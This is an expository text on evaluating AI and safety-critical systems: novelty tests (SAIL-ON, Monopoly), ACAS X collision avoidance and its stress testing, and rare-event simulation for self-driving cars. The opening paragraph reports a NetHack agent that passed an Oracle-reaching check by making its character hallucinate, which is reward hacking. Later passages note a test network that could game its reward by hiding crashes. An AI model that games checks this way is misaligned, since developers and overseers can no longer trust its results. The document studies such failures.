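The people who write NetHack tests can overlook parts of the game too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected solutions, retells a 2024 experiment in which a learned agent had to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent passed the success check in 40 per cent of games, far more than anyone had managed before. It had learned to make its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look, and the check only tested whether something that looked like the Oracle was next to the agent. Hallucination was always part of NetHack's rules, but the check's writer had not allowed for it.

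### Changing the rules during play

NetHack's rules are fixed only within one version. LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) reports that the new version has more than 3,100 fixes and changes. A program trained on the old version would face all of them at once, without being told which ones mattered.

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme to test agents on this kind of change. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) aimed to produce systems that act appropriately in situations they were not built for. An agent first learns an ordinary task. At some point the evaluators alter the task, and the agent has to notice and cope. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) lists three abilities to measure: detecting the novelty, characterising it (working out what has changed) and accommodating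 it (performing well afterwards).

Monopoly was one of the test games. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), a trial consists of 100 games against three simple computer players. The evaluators introduce a change in one of these games and keep it for the rest of the trial. They use three kinds of change, labelled CN, AN and RN (most likely for class, attribute and representation), each at easy, medium and hard levels. A class change would add a new kind of thing, an attribute change would alter a property such as a rent, and a representation change would present the same game differently.

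Here are some of the results, in per cent:

| Change | Changes detected | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| CN, hard | 48 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| AN, medium | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| AN, hard | 75 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| RN, hard | 32 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

Four equally good players would each win 25 per cent of games. The agent won far more than that in ordinary Monopoly, but a hard CN change removed almost all of its advantage. The best competing team's agent was weaker in the ordinary game, but the change hurt it much less, so skill at the original task did not predict how well an agent coped with this change.

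The agent noticed only 32 per cent of the hard RN changes but won more often than in the unaltered game. It may not have needed to notice them, since a change can leave the best strategy intact or even make the game easier. The win rate after a change therefore reflects both how well the agent adapted and how much harder or easier the change made the game. Separating the two would require comparing the agent with a copy trained on the altered game from the start.

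Randomness makes changes slower to detect. If a die shows a seven, one roll is enough to know that something has changed. But suppose a fair die now shows six a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. Each six multiplies the odds that the die has changed by 1.5 (1/4 divided by 1/6), and each roll of another number multiplies them by 0.9 (3/4 divided by 5/6). On average the odds grow by about 2.3 per cent per roll, so they take around 206 rolls to grow a hundredfold. This assumes that the agent is already watching for extra sixes. An agent that checks for thousands of possible changes needs stronger evidence for each, or it will raise false alarms about fair dice.

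### Novel to whom?

According to *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical-reasoning tests, SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers were using inconsistent definitions, and proposed a framework that defines a family of types of novelty. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as the difference between two environments, without reference to any agent.

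We can state the disagreement precisely using the Markov decision process from the first section. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true transition probabilities and Q(s′ | s, a) the agent's model of them. On the environment-based definition, novelty is any difference from the original task in the states, actions, P or rewards. On an agent-based definition, an outcome s′ is novel if Q(s′ | s, a) = 0, meaning that it is impossible under the agent's model. A series of outcomes is also novel if it is much less probable under Q than under some alternative model, as with the loaded die. Low probability alone isn't enough, or every shuffle of a pack of cards would be novel, since each order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67.

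The attack on KataGo was novel under the agent-based definition but not under the environment-based one. The rules of Go stayed the same, but the program's estimates of its chance of winning were badly wrong. In Monopoly, the environment changed in every altered trial, though some changes made little difference to the agent's results. In the Oracle experiment, hallucination violated the assumptions of another observer, the person who had written the success check.

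The agent-based definition is closer to what an operator needs to know, but it is harder to apply. Many learned policies have no explicit Q. A network that maps observations directly to actions makes assumptions only in the sense that its actions work well in some situations and badly in others, so evaluators have to infer novelty from performance. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) attributes the same perspective to earlier frameworks, such as Langley's from 2020. But performance can stay the same or improve when the world has changed, as the Monopoly results show, and it can fall because of bad luck. Once an agent has adapted, the situation is no longer novel to it, even though the environment still differs from the original.

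### Novelties from a list

One objection to such tests is that their designers have to think of each change beforehand, so the tests draw from a finite list and look more like a large closed event space than an open one. SAIL-ON, for example, classified novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

One reply is that only the agent and its makers need to be ignorant of the list. DARPA funded a separate evaluator to run the Monopoly trials, so the team that built the agent did not evaluate it. If the evaluator also keeps the changes secret, the team can't write a rule for each one, and the agent has to rely on something more general. This reply is good for individual changes but weaker for categories of change, because a team that knows the rules may change can build an agent that monitors them. The research teams in the programme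 knew the categories and, as *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) reports, helped to refine them by adding the grades of difficulty.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations* uses a program to generate the changes instead of having experts pick them by hand. It describes an environment in a formal language based on one used for planning problems, then transforms the description to produce an unlimited number of new environments. However, the generator can produce only environments that its language can express.

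Both replies make a test harder to prepare for, and an agent that passes has shown it can handle changes its developers did not know about. But its score only measures performance on the changes that one evaluator or generator tends to produce. An estimate of the unseen mass from such trials would have the same limit.

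## Aircraft collision avoidance: a policy computed from a probability model

A NetHack bot can die thousands of times while it learns, but a collision-avoidance system for airliners has almost no accidents to learn from. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transports of about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, someone who flew around the clock would go more than 11,000 years, on average, before being in a collision.

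Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory therefore wrote a probability model of how aircraft and pilots behave and computed the best policy from it, instead of having their new system, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), learn by trial and error. The first section did much the same for the taxi trip. ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

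### The hand-written rules

All large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to locate them. If one (the "intruder") becomes a threat, TCAS issues an advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction about climbing or descending, never about turning.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS extends both aircraft's current paths in straight lines to estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it picks the direction that gives more separation, assuming that the pilots start to respond after five seconds. Many other rules compensate for noisy sensors and for pilots who don't respond as assumed.

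In July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew followed a TCAS advisory to descend. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed the rules to handle this situation. By then TCAS had so many interacting rules that any revision was difficult, and Kochenderfer and his colleagues argue that making it more robust in general required a different design.

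### Working backwards from the collision

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version for two aircraft flying towards each other. Its state has five variables:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the system's own aircraft, from −1,000 to 1,000 feet in steps of 100;
- the own aircraft's vertical speed, from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute in steps of 250;
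- the intruder's vertical speed, in the same steps;
- the time until the aircraft are horizontally closest, from 0 to 40 seconds;
- the last advisory and how soon the pilot will respond to it, with 23 possibilities.

There are 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 states, or about 8.7 million. Once a second, the system can issue no advisory or instruct the pilot to climb or descend at at least 1,500 feet per minute. After a first advisory, it can also increase the rate to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse the direction or end the advisory.

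In the model, an aircraft that isn't following an advisory has a random vertical acceleration each second, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The pilot responds to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to later ones after three.

A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a first advisory, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening, while each second without an advisory reduces the total by 0.0001. One near mid-air collision is therefore as bad as 100 first advisories. The researchers chose these numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

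The computation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. It then moves back one second at a time, using this formula for every state s:

J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J_(k−1)(s′)]

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and J_(k−1)(s′) is the expected cost from the next state s′, computed in the previous step. This method is called dynamic programming.

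Suppose an intruder is slightly above and 20 seconds away, and no advisory is active. To keep the sum short, the program replaces the continuous range of accelerations with five cases. The case in which neither aircraft accelerates has probability 1/3. In the other four, which have probability 1/6 each, one aircraft accelerates up or down. Two of those four push the aircraft together and two push them apart. The immediate costs below come from the model, but the costs from the next states are invented.

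| Action | Immediate cost | Next state: pushed together (1/3) | Next state: no change (1/3) | Next state: pushed apart (1/3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | −0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.0149 |
| Descend | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0130 |
| Climb | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.0300 |

Descending is cheapest, so the state's expected cost is 0.0130, and the program uses this number when it reaches the states 21 seconds from closest approach. (A next state usually falls between grid points, in which case the program takes a weighted average of the points around it.)

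Computing the full table took less than a minute on one processor core. In flight, the system only looks up the cost of each available action and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Every possible path to a collision contributes to those costs in proportion to its probability under the model, including rare paths that a program relying on samples could miss.

The computed policy surprised many engineers who had worked on TCAS because, when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude, it delays its alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher. An early advisory might be unnecessary, or it might send the pilot the wrong way and need reversing.

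### Testing on simulated traffic

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first compared TCAS with the computed policy in a million simulated head-on encounters. The computed policy had 3 near-collisions, compared with 169 for TCAS, and issued about 30 per cent fewer alerts. But the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model that was used to compute the policy.

They then used an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic encounters between aircraft, which Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of radar data. The model first draws values for 16 linked variables, such as the class of airspace and each aircraft's speed, and then varies the turn and climb rates over time as the recorded aircraft did. In the simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0113 with TCAS and 0.0009 with the computed policy. Both systems alerted about 93 per cent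 of the time.

By 2012, the developers were also replaying radar records of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS. They also report each system's risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, so ACAS X removed about 95 per cent of the risk and TCAS about 91 per cent.

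Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce later figures for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners:

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collision probability, Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
| Near-collision probability, second dataset | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| Near-collision probability, third dataset | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
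| Aircraft receiving alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

The safety gains are much smaller than the fifty-fold difference in the first head-on test, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the versions and encounters differ. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the policy was no longer tested on the model it was computed from. Another is that the developers had spent years tuning it to avoid annoying pilots and controllers, as well as to avoid collisions.

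These probabilities are per encounter, not per flight hour. Each simulation starts with two aircraft near each other, so the computer doesn't have to simulate the millions of uneventful hours between encounters. The Michigan driving tests use importance sampling for a similar purpose. If all the encounters in the first row count equally, ACAS Xa had about 1,000 near-collisions, so the error from chance is only a few per cent. The error from an unrealistic encounter model could be larger, and more simulations would not reduce it.

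### A second learner that looks for failures

The near-collision rate does not tell developers how the remaining failures happen. To find out, Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, in which a second learner tries to make a fixed policy fail inside a simulator. It controls the disturbances, meaning the random events that the policy has to cope with. Its reward has three parts:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s;
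- at the end, a fixed reward R_E if there was a near-collision;
- at the end, −d if there was none, where d is how close the aircraft came to each other.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the first part is higher for likely paths. Suppose one path to a near-collision needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs two with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.0001. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first path and −9.4 for the second, so the searcher ranks the first higher. Until the searcher finds a near-collision, the distance d shows whether it is getting closer to one.

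The adversary that beat KataGo was rewarded only for winning. In traffic, rewarding an adversary only for causing a crash would be of little use, because a vehicle that is free to do anything can nearly always cause one.

The ACAS X prototype was a closed program with hidden internal state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) says that the simulator, with its models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, was also too complicated to control piece by piece. The searcher therefore chose the simulator's random seeds, and it could return to any moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It searched over the seeds with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses to choose moves.

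Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried the prototype, with 2,000 simulations for each. They found near-collisions in 18.

Several of these happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. In one, ACAS X advised a climb, but by the time the pilot began it, the aircraft was below the other one and climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. In another encounter, one aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended fast. In others, a pilot flew the opposite way to the advisory during the delay before complying, which pilots don't normally do.

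The paper also gives probability densities for individual paths, 5.3 × 10^−18 for the altitude crossing and 6.5 × 10^−17 for the fast turn. The fast turn's density is about 12 times as high, although the paper calls that turn operationally very unlikely. These densities seem to be only a rough guide to which failure is more plausible, and they are not the probability of an accident.

In the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or 2,000 simulations were too few to find one. The search can't distinguish between these, so it can't prove that a system is safe. It also doesn't estimate how often the system fails, which depends on all the ways to fail, not just the most likely one. For example, if a million other ways to fail were each a hundredth as likely as the most likely one, together they would be 10,000 times as likely as it.

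Dynamic programming can compute a policy's failure probability by running the backward step with the policy fixed and counting only near-collisions. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos did this for all 8.7 million states in eight seconds. They estimated that ordinary simulation would take 17 years, even at one minute per state. But these probabilities apply only to the simplified model, whereas stress testing runs the actual software.

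Stress testing also depends on a model. The model in these searches had perfect sensors and pilots who all eventually obeyed, so the searches could not have found a repeat of Überlingen, where a crew kept descending after being told to climb.

Lee and colleagues also describe a way to find encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS does not. Two simulators, one for each system, run on the same seeds, and the searcher gains R_E if the first ends in a near-collision but loses R_E if the second does. This can reveal what a replacement does worse even when it is safer on average. (Developers can also train a policy against a searcher of this kind, which the section on risk-averse objectives takes up.)

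### Why aviation suits the method, and what happens when the model is wrong

Dynamic programming needs a small state space. Adding one variable with 21 values would increase the table from 8.7 million states to 183 million, and adding two would increase it to 3.9 billion. Collision avoidance stays manageable partly because advisories affect only vertical motion. To handle turning aircraft, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos treated horizontal motion separately, computing the probability of each possible time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. The system can use these probabilities to take a weighted average of values in the table for vertical motion.

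Standard procedures also help. Pilots receive one of a few instructions and have a prescribed way to respond, and two equipped aircraft exchange messages so that they don't both climb. The system mostly needs an intruder's altitude and speed, whatever kind of aircraft it is. A driving system would need much more information about a child, a fallen power line or a flooded road.

A policy can be optimal for its model and still make mistakes. The 2011 version never issues a first alert in the last five seconds, because in its model the pilot would respond too late. A real pilot might respond sooner, so an alert could still help. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that such a policy can be less safe when pilots depart from the fixed response model, and they replace that model with a probabilistic one.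 ACAS X also allows for a wide range of response delays.

The developers had not modelled encounters between aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways, and in these encounters ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS. The omission mostly caused unnecessary alerts, since parallel approaches are safe unless someone makes a mistake.

Smaller errors in the model mattered less. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos computed a policy for random accelerations of 8 feet per second squared and tested it with values from 0 to 15. The policy became less safe when the real accelerations were larger than modelled, but it remained much better than TCAS. They also computed a policy using three models at once, judging each action by its worst result under any of the three. On the radar-based encounters, this reduced the near-collision probability from 0.0009 to 0.0003 and raised the alert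 rate from 93 to 96 per cent. This method protects only against errors that the chosen models cover.

FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in 2018, and that US and European regulators have since acted to permit its use. ACAS X is now a family of systems, including ACAS Xo for special operations such as the parallel approaches that the earlier model left out. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* also lists versions for large drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and helicopters (Xr), and mentions billions of simulated flight hours.

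In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that the airliner's collision-warning system worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because it blocks such instructions at low altitude. ACAS Xa has a similar limit. At a hearing in July 2025, Neal Suchy, who manages the TCAS programme at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that ACAS Xa, too, would have given only a traffic alert. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter alerted its crew 73 seconds before the collision.

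The accident led to bills in Congress. One of them includes provisions on ACAS Xa and Xr, according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. Lawmakers have since agreed in principle to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, though Congress still has to approve the requirement.

Suchy said the FAA would have to lower the altitude limits for the collision avoidance system to tell pilots to climb or descend over the Potomac. The system might then tell a low-flying aircraft to descend. In 2011, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos had suggested handling this risk inside the model by adding height above the ground as a variable and heavily penalizing descend advisories at low altitude.

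## The Michigan driving tests: making rare crashes frequent enough to measure

Each simulated encounter for ACAS X starts with two aircraft already near each other. Cars are near each other most of the time but rarely collide. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, or about one crash every 530,000 miles. Self-driving software this safe would have to drive a very long way, even in a simulator, before it crashed enough times for anyone to measure its crash rate.

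Feng worked at the University of Michigan with the traffic engineer Henry Liu. Their group makes the other cars in the simulator drive dangerously much more often than real drivers do, and then corrects the crash count for this.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn from as well as hard to measure. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to the way neural networks learn. Training changes a network's parameters θ in many small steps, each of which follows the gradient, the direction of change that most improves the objective. The exact gradient is an average over every possible situation, so training programs estimate it from a batch of n samples:

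μ̃ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the gradient computed from sample i alone. The estimate is correct on average, but if only one sample in a million contains a dangerous situation, almost every batch contains only ordinary driving.

Liu and Feng divide the samples into critical events B and ordinary events A. They then define a second estimator that counts only the critical ones:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ × I_B(Xᵢ)

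I_B(Xᵢ) is 1 if sample Xᵢ is critical and 0 otherwise. They define the rarity r as −log₁₀ P(B), so r is 3 if one sample in a thousand is critical. They prove that, under two assumptions, both estimators have the same average, but the variance of μ̂ is lower by a factor of at least 10^r. When r is 3, a learner that used all the data would need at least 1,000 times as many samples to get an equally precise gradient.

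Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, r, which is a logarithm. The factor 10^r equals 1/P(B), so it only doubles when critical events become half as likely. The theorem doesn't make critical data easier to find. Someone still has to drive or simulate the ordinary miles, because n counts every sample.

One of the assumptions is that ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, or E[Y × I_A] = 0. This can be exactly true in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and every action leads to the same expected return v. A standard training method multiplies the return by the gradient of log π(a | s), which on average gives

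Σ π(a | s) × v × ∇log π(a | s) = v × ∇Σ π(a | s) = v × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The Michigan group trains the surrounding cars to test another car. When nothing they do can affect the chance of a crash, that moment adds only noise, and the program can drop it.

The assumption is much less plausible for the self-driving car's own policy, because its reward would normally include progress and comfort, which its actions affect all the time. It is also implausible for perception, since a network learns what pedestrians look like mostly from pedestrians who are in no danger. Dropping ordinary samples would change the average gradient as well as the noise. Liu and Feng say the condition doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as ordinary data contribute far less than critical data. They add that each driving task needs its own definition of a critical event, and leave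 most of these definitions to later work.

The other assumption is that squared gradients are on average as large in critical samples as in ordinary ones. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. It may stop being true later. Suppose one sample in a thousand is critical, and the squared gradient averages 1,000 in critical samples and 1 in ordinary ones. Each group then contributes about half the variance, so dropping the ordinary samples only halves it. The factor of 10^r is therefore best read as a measure of how hard it is to start learning.

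The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from. Liu and Feng note that in perception, ordinary examples can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for unbalanced data can only handle ratios of about a thousand to one.

### Why plain simulation takes 190 million tests

In the group's basic experiment, a simulated self-driving car travels 400 metres along a two-lane highway, among vehicles that behave like recorded human drivers. It crashed in one in 6.3 million of these tests, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷. Feng and colleagues wanted to know the crash rate with 90 per cent confidence to within 30 per cent, which they call a relative half-width of 0.3.

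If each test ends in a crash with a small probability p, the number of crashes in n tests averages np and has a standard deviation of about √(np). In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. The testers therefore need

1.645 × √(np) ≤ 0.3 × np

which means that np has to be at least (1.645/0.3)², or about 30. They need to see about 30 crashes, however rare crashes are. With p at 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, this takes 1.9 × 10⁸ tests, or 76 million kilometres of simulated driving. Each new version of the software would need the same again.

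### Importance sampling

The usual way to reduce this number is importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then reweights them.

Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in dangerously in one test out of 100,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is one in a million, so plain simulation would need about 30 million tests to produce 30 crashes. If the testers instead make the driver cut in during half of the tests, 1,000 tests produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes.

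To correct for this, they weight each crash by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the events leading to it are in ordinary traffic divided by how probable they are in the test. For a cut-in, this is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million, which is the correct value.

In a longer test, the other vehicles make many random decisions, and the likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for each decision:

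W(x) = P(x)/q(x) = Π P(u_k | s_k)/q(u_k | s_k)

Here x is the whole episode, u_k is what the other vehicles do at step k, and s_k is the situation at that step. P is the naturalistic distribution, a model of ordinary traffic, and q is the test distribution. The car under test responds the same way under both, so its behaviour cancels out. Testers can therefore use the method on a car without knowing how its software works.

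The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) if q gives some probability to every episode that could end in a crash under P. Even then, nearly every individual run can underestimate the risk. Suppose the driver ahead also stops dead in one test out of 100,000 under P, again causing a crash a tenth of the time, so that the true crash probability is two in a million. The testers have overlooked this hazard, and their test distribution makes it happen only once in a million tests. A run of 1,000 tests will then almost certainly contain no such crash and give an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value. The average over all runs is still correct because about one run in 10,000 will contain such a crash, whose likelihood ratio of 10 raises that run's estimate to about 0.01, or 5,000 times the true value.

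*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for the best possible test distribution. This distribution produces only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every failure then has the same weight, which equals the overall failure probability, so a single test would give that probability exactly. But testers would need to know the overall failure probability already to construct this distribution.

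The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal distribution in stages. It runs a batch of simulations and keeps those that came closest to failure, such as the worst tenth. It then adjusts the test distribution to make similar runs more likely, using likelihood ratios to correct for the distribution that produced them. It repeats these steps until the worst tenth are actual failures.

Subset simulation divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it might first estimate how often the gap between two cars falls below ten metres, then how often it falls below five metres in the runs where it fell below ten, and so on down to a collision. If each step has a probability of one in ten, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The program gets enough runs for each step by making small changes to the runs that came closest to a collision in the step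 before. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists multilevel splitting, a close relative of this method, and importance sampling as the two main ways to estimate the probability of rare events.

Both methods need a measure of how close a run came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision during the run. It also explains why testers estimate a probability instead of trying to prove that a car is correct. A car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and whether that is correct depends on who else is in danger and which exceptions the rules allow.

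### Precise estimates that miss half the failures

Testers can also train a network to produce the test distribution. The methods of Corso and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues treat the random events around a policy as the actions of an opponent, as adaptive stress testing does, but they estimate a probability of failure instead of looking for the likeliest one. If the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance, the ideal opponent multiplies each disturbance's natural probability by

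Q(s, a)/V(s)

where V(s) is the chance of failure from state s and Q(s, a) is the chance of failure after disturbance a. A gust of wind that triples the chance of failure should therefore be three times as common in the tests. The program doesn't know V or Q at first, so it estimates them as it goes along.

Corso and colleagues tested their methods on a controller that balances a pendulum upright. Random pushes make the pendulum fall, to the left or the right, in about two of every 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, plain simulation would produce about one fall, and its estimates of the fall rate were off by about 100 per cent on average. Their most accurate method used a network that learned directly from whole runs. With a single test distribution, the method's estimates were 51 per cent too low on average and differed by only about 2 percentage points across the ten repetitions. It had usually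 found only one of the two directions of fall. With two distributions, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error dropped to 10 per cent.

Xu and colleagues had the same problem in a simulated left turn with one oncoming car, where the true crash probability was 1.7 in a million. Their version of the cross-entropy method produced plenty of crashes, but its estimates in five repetitions were almost identical and all close to zero. They suspect it concentrated on some ways of crashing and missed others. Their own method gave an average estimate of 2.8 in a million after about 1,000 episodes, but the spread of its estimates was about as large as that average. Plain simulation would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash.

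Close agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right, because all the runs may have missed the same kind of failure. A pendulum has only two ways to fall, and Corso and colleagues could find its true failure rate by running five million plain simulations. Their methods also failed in early trials with many disturbances to control, and traffic has far more disturbances than a pendulum.

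### Teaching other cars when to misbehave

If testers altered what every vehicle does at every moment, the likelihood ratio of an episode would be the product of many factors. Suppose there are 1,000 factors, each equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The product averages 1, but it is below 0.007 in half of all episodes, so the estimate would depend on a few episodes with very large weights.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving nearly all the traffic unchanged. Every tenth of a second, their program takes each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies its natural probability by a rough estimate of the chance that it causes a crash within about a second. If the result is zero for every vehicle, the moment is uncritical and all the vehicles drive naturally. Otherwise, the program selects the most dangerous vehicle and manoeuvre, and a neural network outputs the probability, ε, that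 the vehicle carries out that manoeuvre.

For example, suppose the natural probability of a cut-in is 0.001 and the network sets ε to 0.2. If the vehicle cuts in, the episode's likelihood ratio is multiplied by 0.005. If it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. The ratio doesn't change at uncritical moments.

The group's training method, dense deep reinforcement learning, removes uncritical moments from the training data and connects each critical moment directly to the next. In one simulated crash, a vehicle ahead cut in and forced the car under test to brake. Another vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and hit the car under test. An ordinary learner would have to pass the credit for this crash back through 28 uncritical steps, whose estimated values are mostly random early in training. With those steps removed, the credit passes directly from the lane change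 to the cut-in.

The researchers compared the two approaches on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received 20 points for each crash it caused. The network trained with the dense method, which dropped 99.3 per cent of steps, learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress. The group's theorem implies that removing that many steps reduces the gradient's variance by about the same percentage, if the assumption about the size of gradients holds.

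A network rewarded only for causing crashes would find some of them, but might make others too rare to measure. For the real task, Feng and colleagues therefore derived the reward from the variance of the crash estimate. If I(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, this variance depends on

Σ q(x) × I(x) × (P(x)/q(x))² = Σ I(x) × P(x)²/q(x)

The sum is large when some crash is much more common in natural traffic than in the test. The network's reward is zero for an episode without a crash. For an episode with a crash, the reward is the negative of the product of two likelihood ratios, one for the network's test distribution and one for the distribution that generated the training data. The network can reduce this penalty by raising the probability of crashes that its test distribution underrepresents.

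Because the reward penalises only crashes, a network that generated its own training data could score well by making the most heavily penalised crashes so rare that they never appeared. Feng and colleagues prevented this by generating all the training data with a fixed behaviour policy, which carries out the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1 per cent at each critical moment and otherwise behaves like natural traffic. The network therefore cannot influence which crashes appear in training, and can improve its reward only by giving suitable probabilities to the crashes that the fixed policy finds.

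When the researchers let the network generate its own data, the resulting tests underestimated how often the car crashed, even though the network's crash rate rose during training, which looked like success. The researchers also proved that the best policy for collecting data would concentrate on crashes to which the current network gives too little weight. Building that policy would require the ideal test distribution, so they kept the constant 1 per cent, though they report that 5 or 10 per cent would generally have worked too.

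### What the tests measured

Here are the results for the 400-metre drive:

| | Natural traffic | Trained test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Tests needed for a half-width of 30 per cent | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The trained traffic produced crashes about 20,000 times as often, but it reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100 because its crashes had unequal weights. Thirty crashes are enough when each counts the same, but the trained traffic needed about 290, which took 91,000 tests.

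The number of tests makes the agreement look more precise than it is. In natural traffic, 234 million tests produced only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark rate is uncertain by about 27 per cent either way. Feng and colleagues also compared rates for separate types of crash, where each benchmark depends on even fewer cases. These comparisons would reveal a large error, but not the absence of a crash type that accounts for a few per cent of the total.

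The method also worked on longer drives. For a 25-kilometre trip on a three-lane highway, it reduced the number of tests needed from 1.7 million to 1,800. Nearly every trip had a critical moment, so the program could skip only 9 per cent of whole trips, but it still skipped 99.76 per cent of steps. At a busy German roundabout, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. The traffic trained on one simulated car also gave an accurate crash rate for a second car without retraining.

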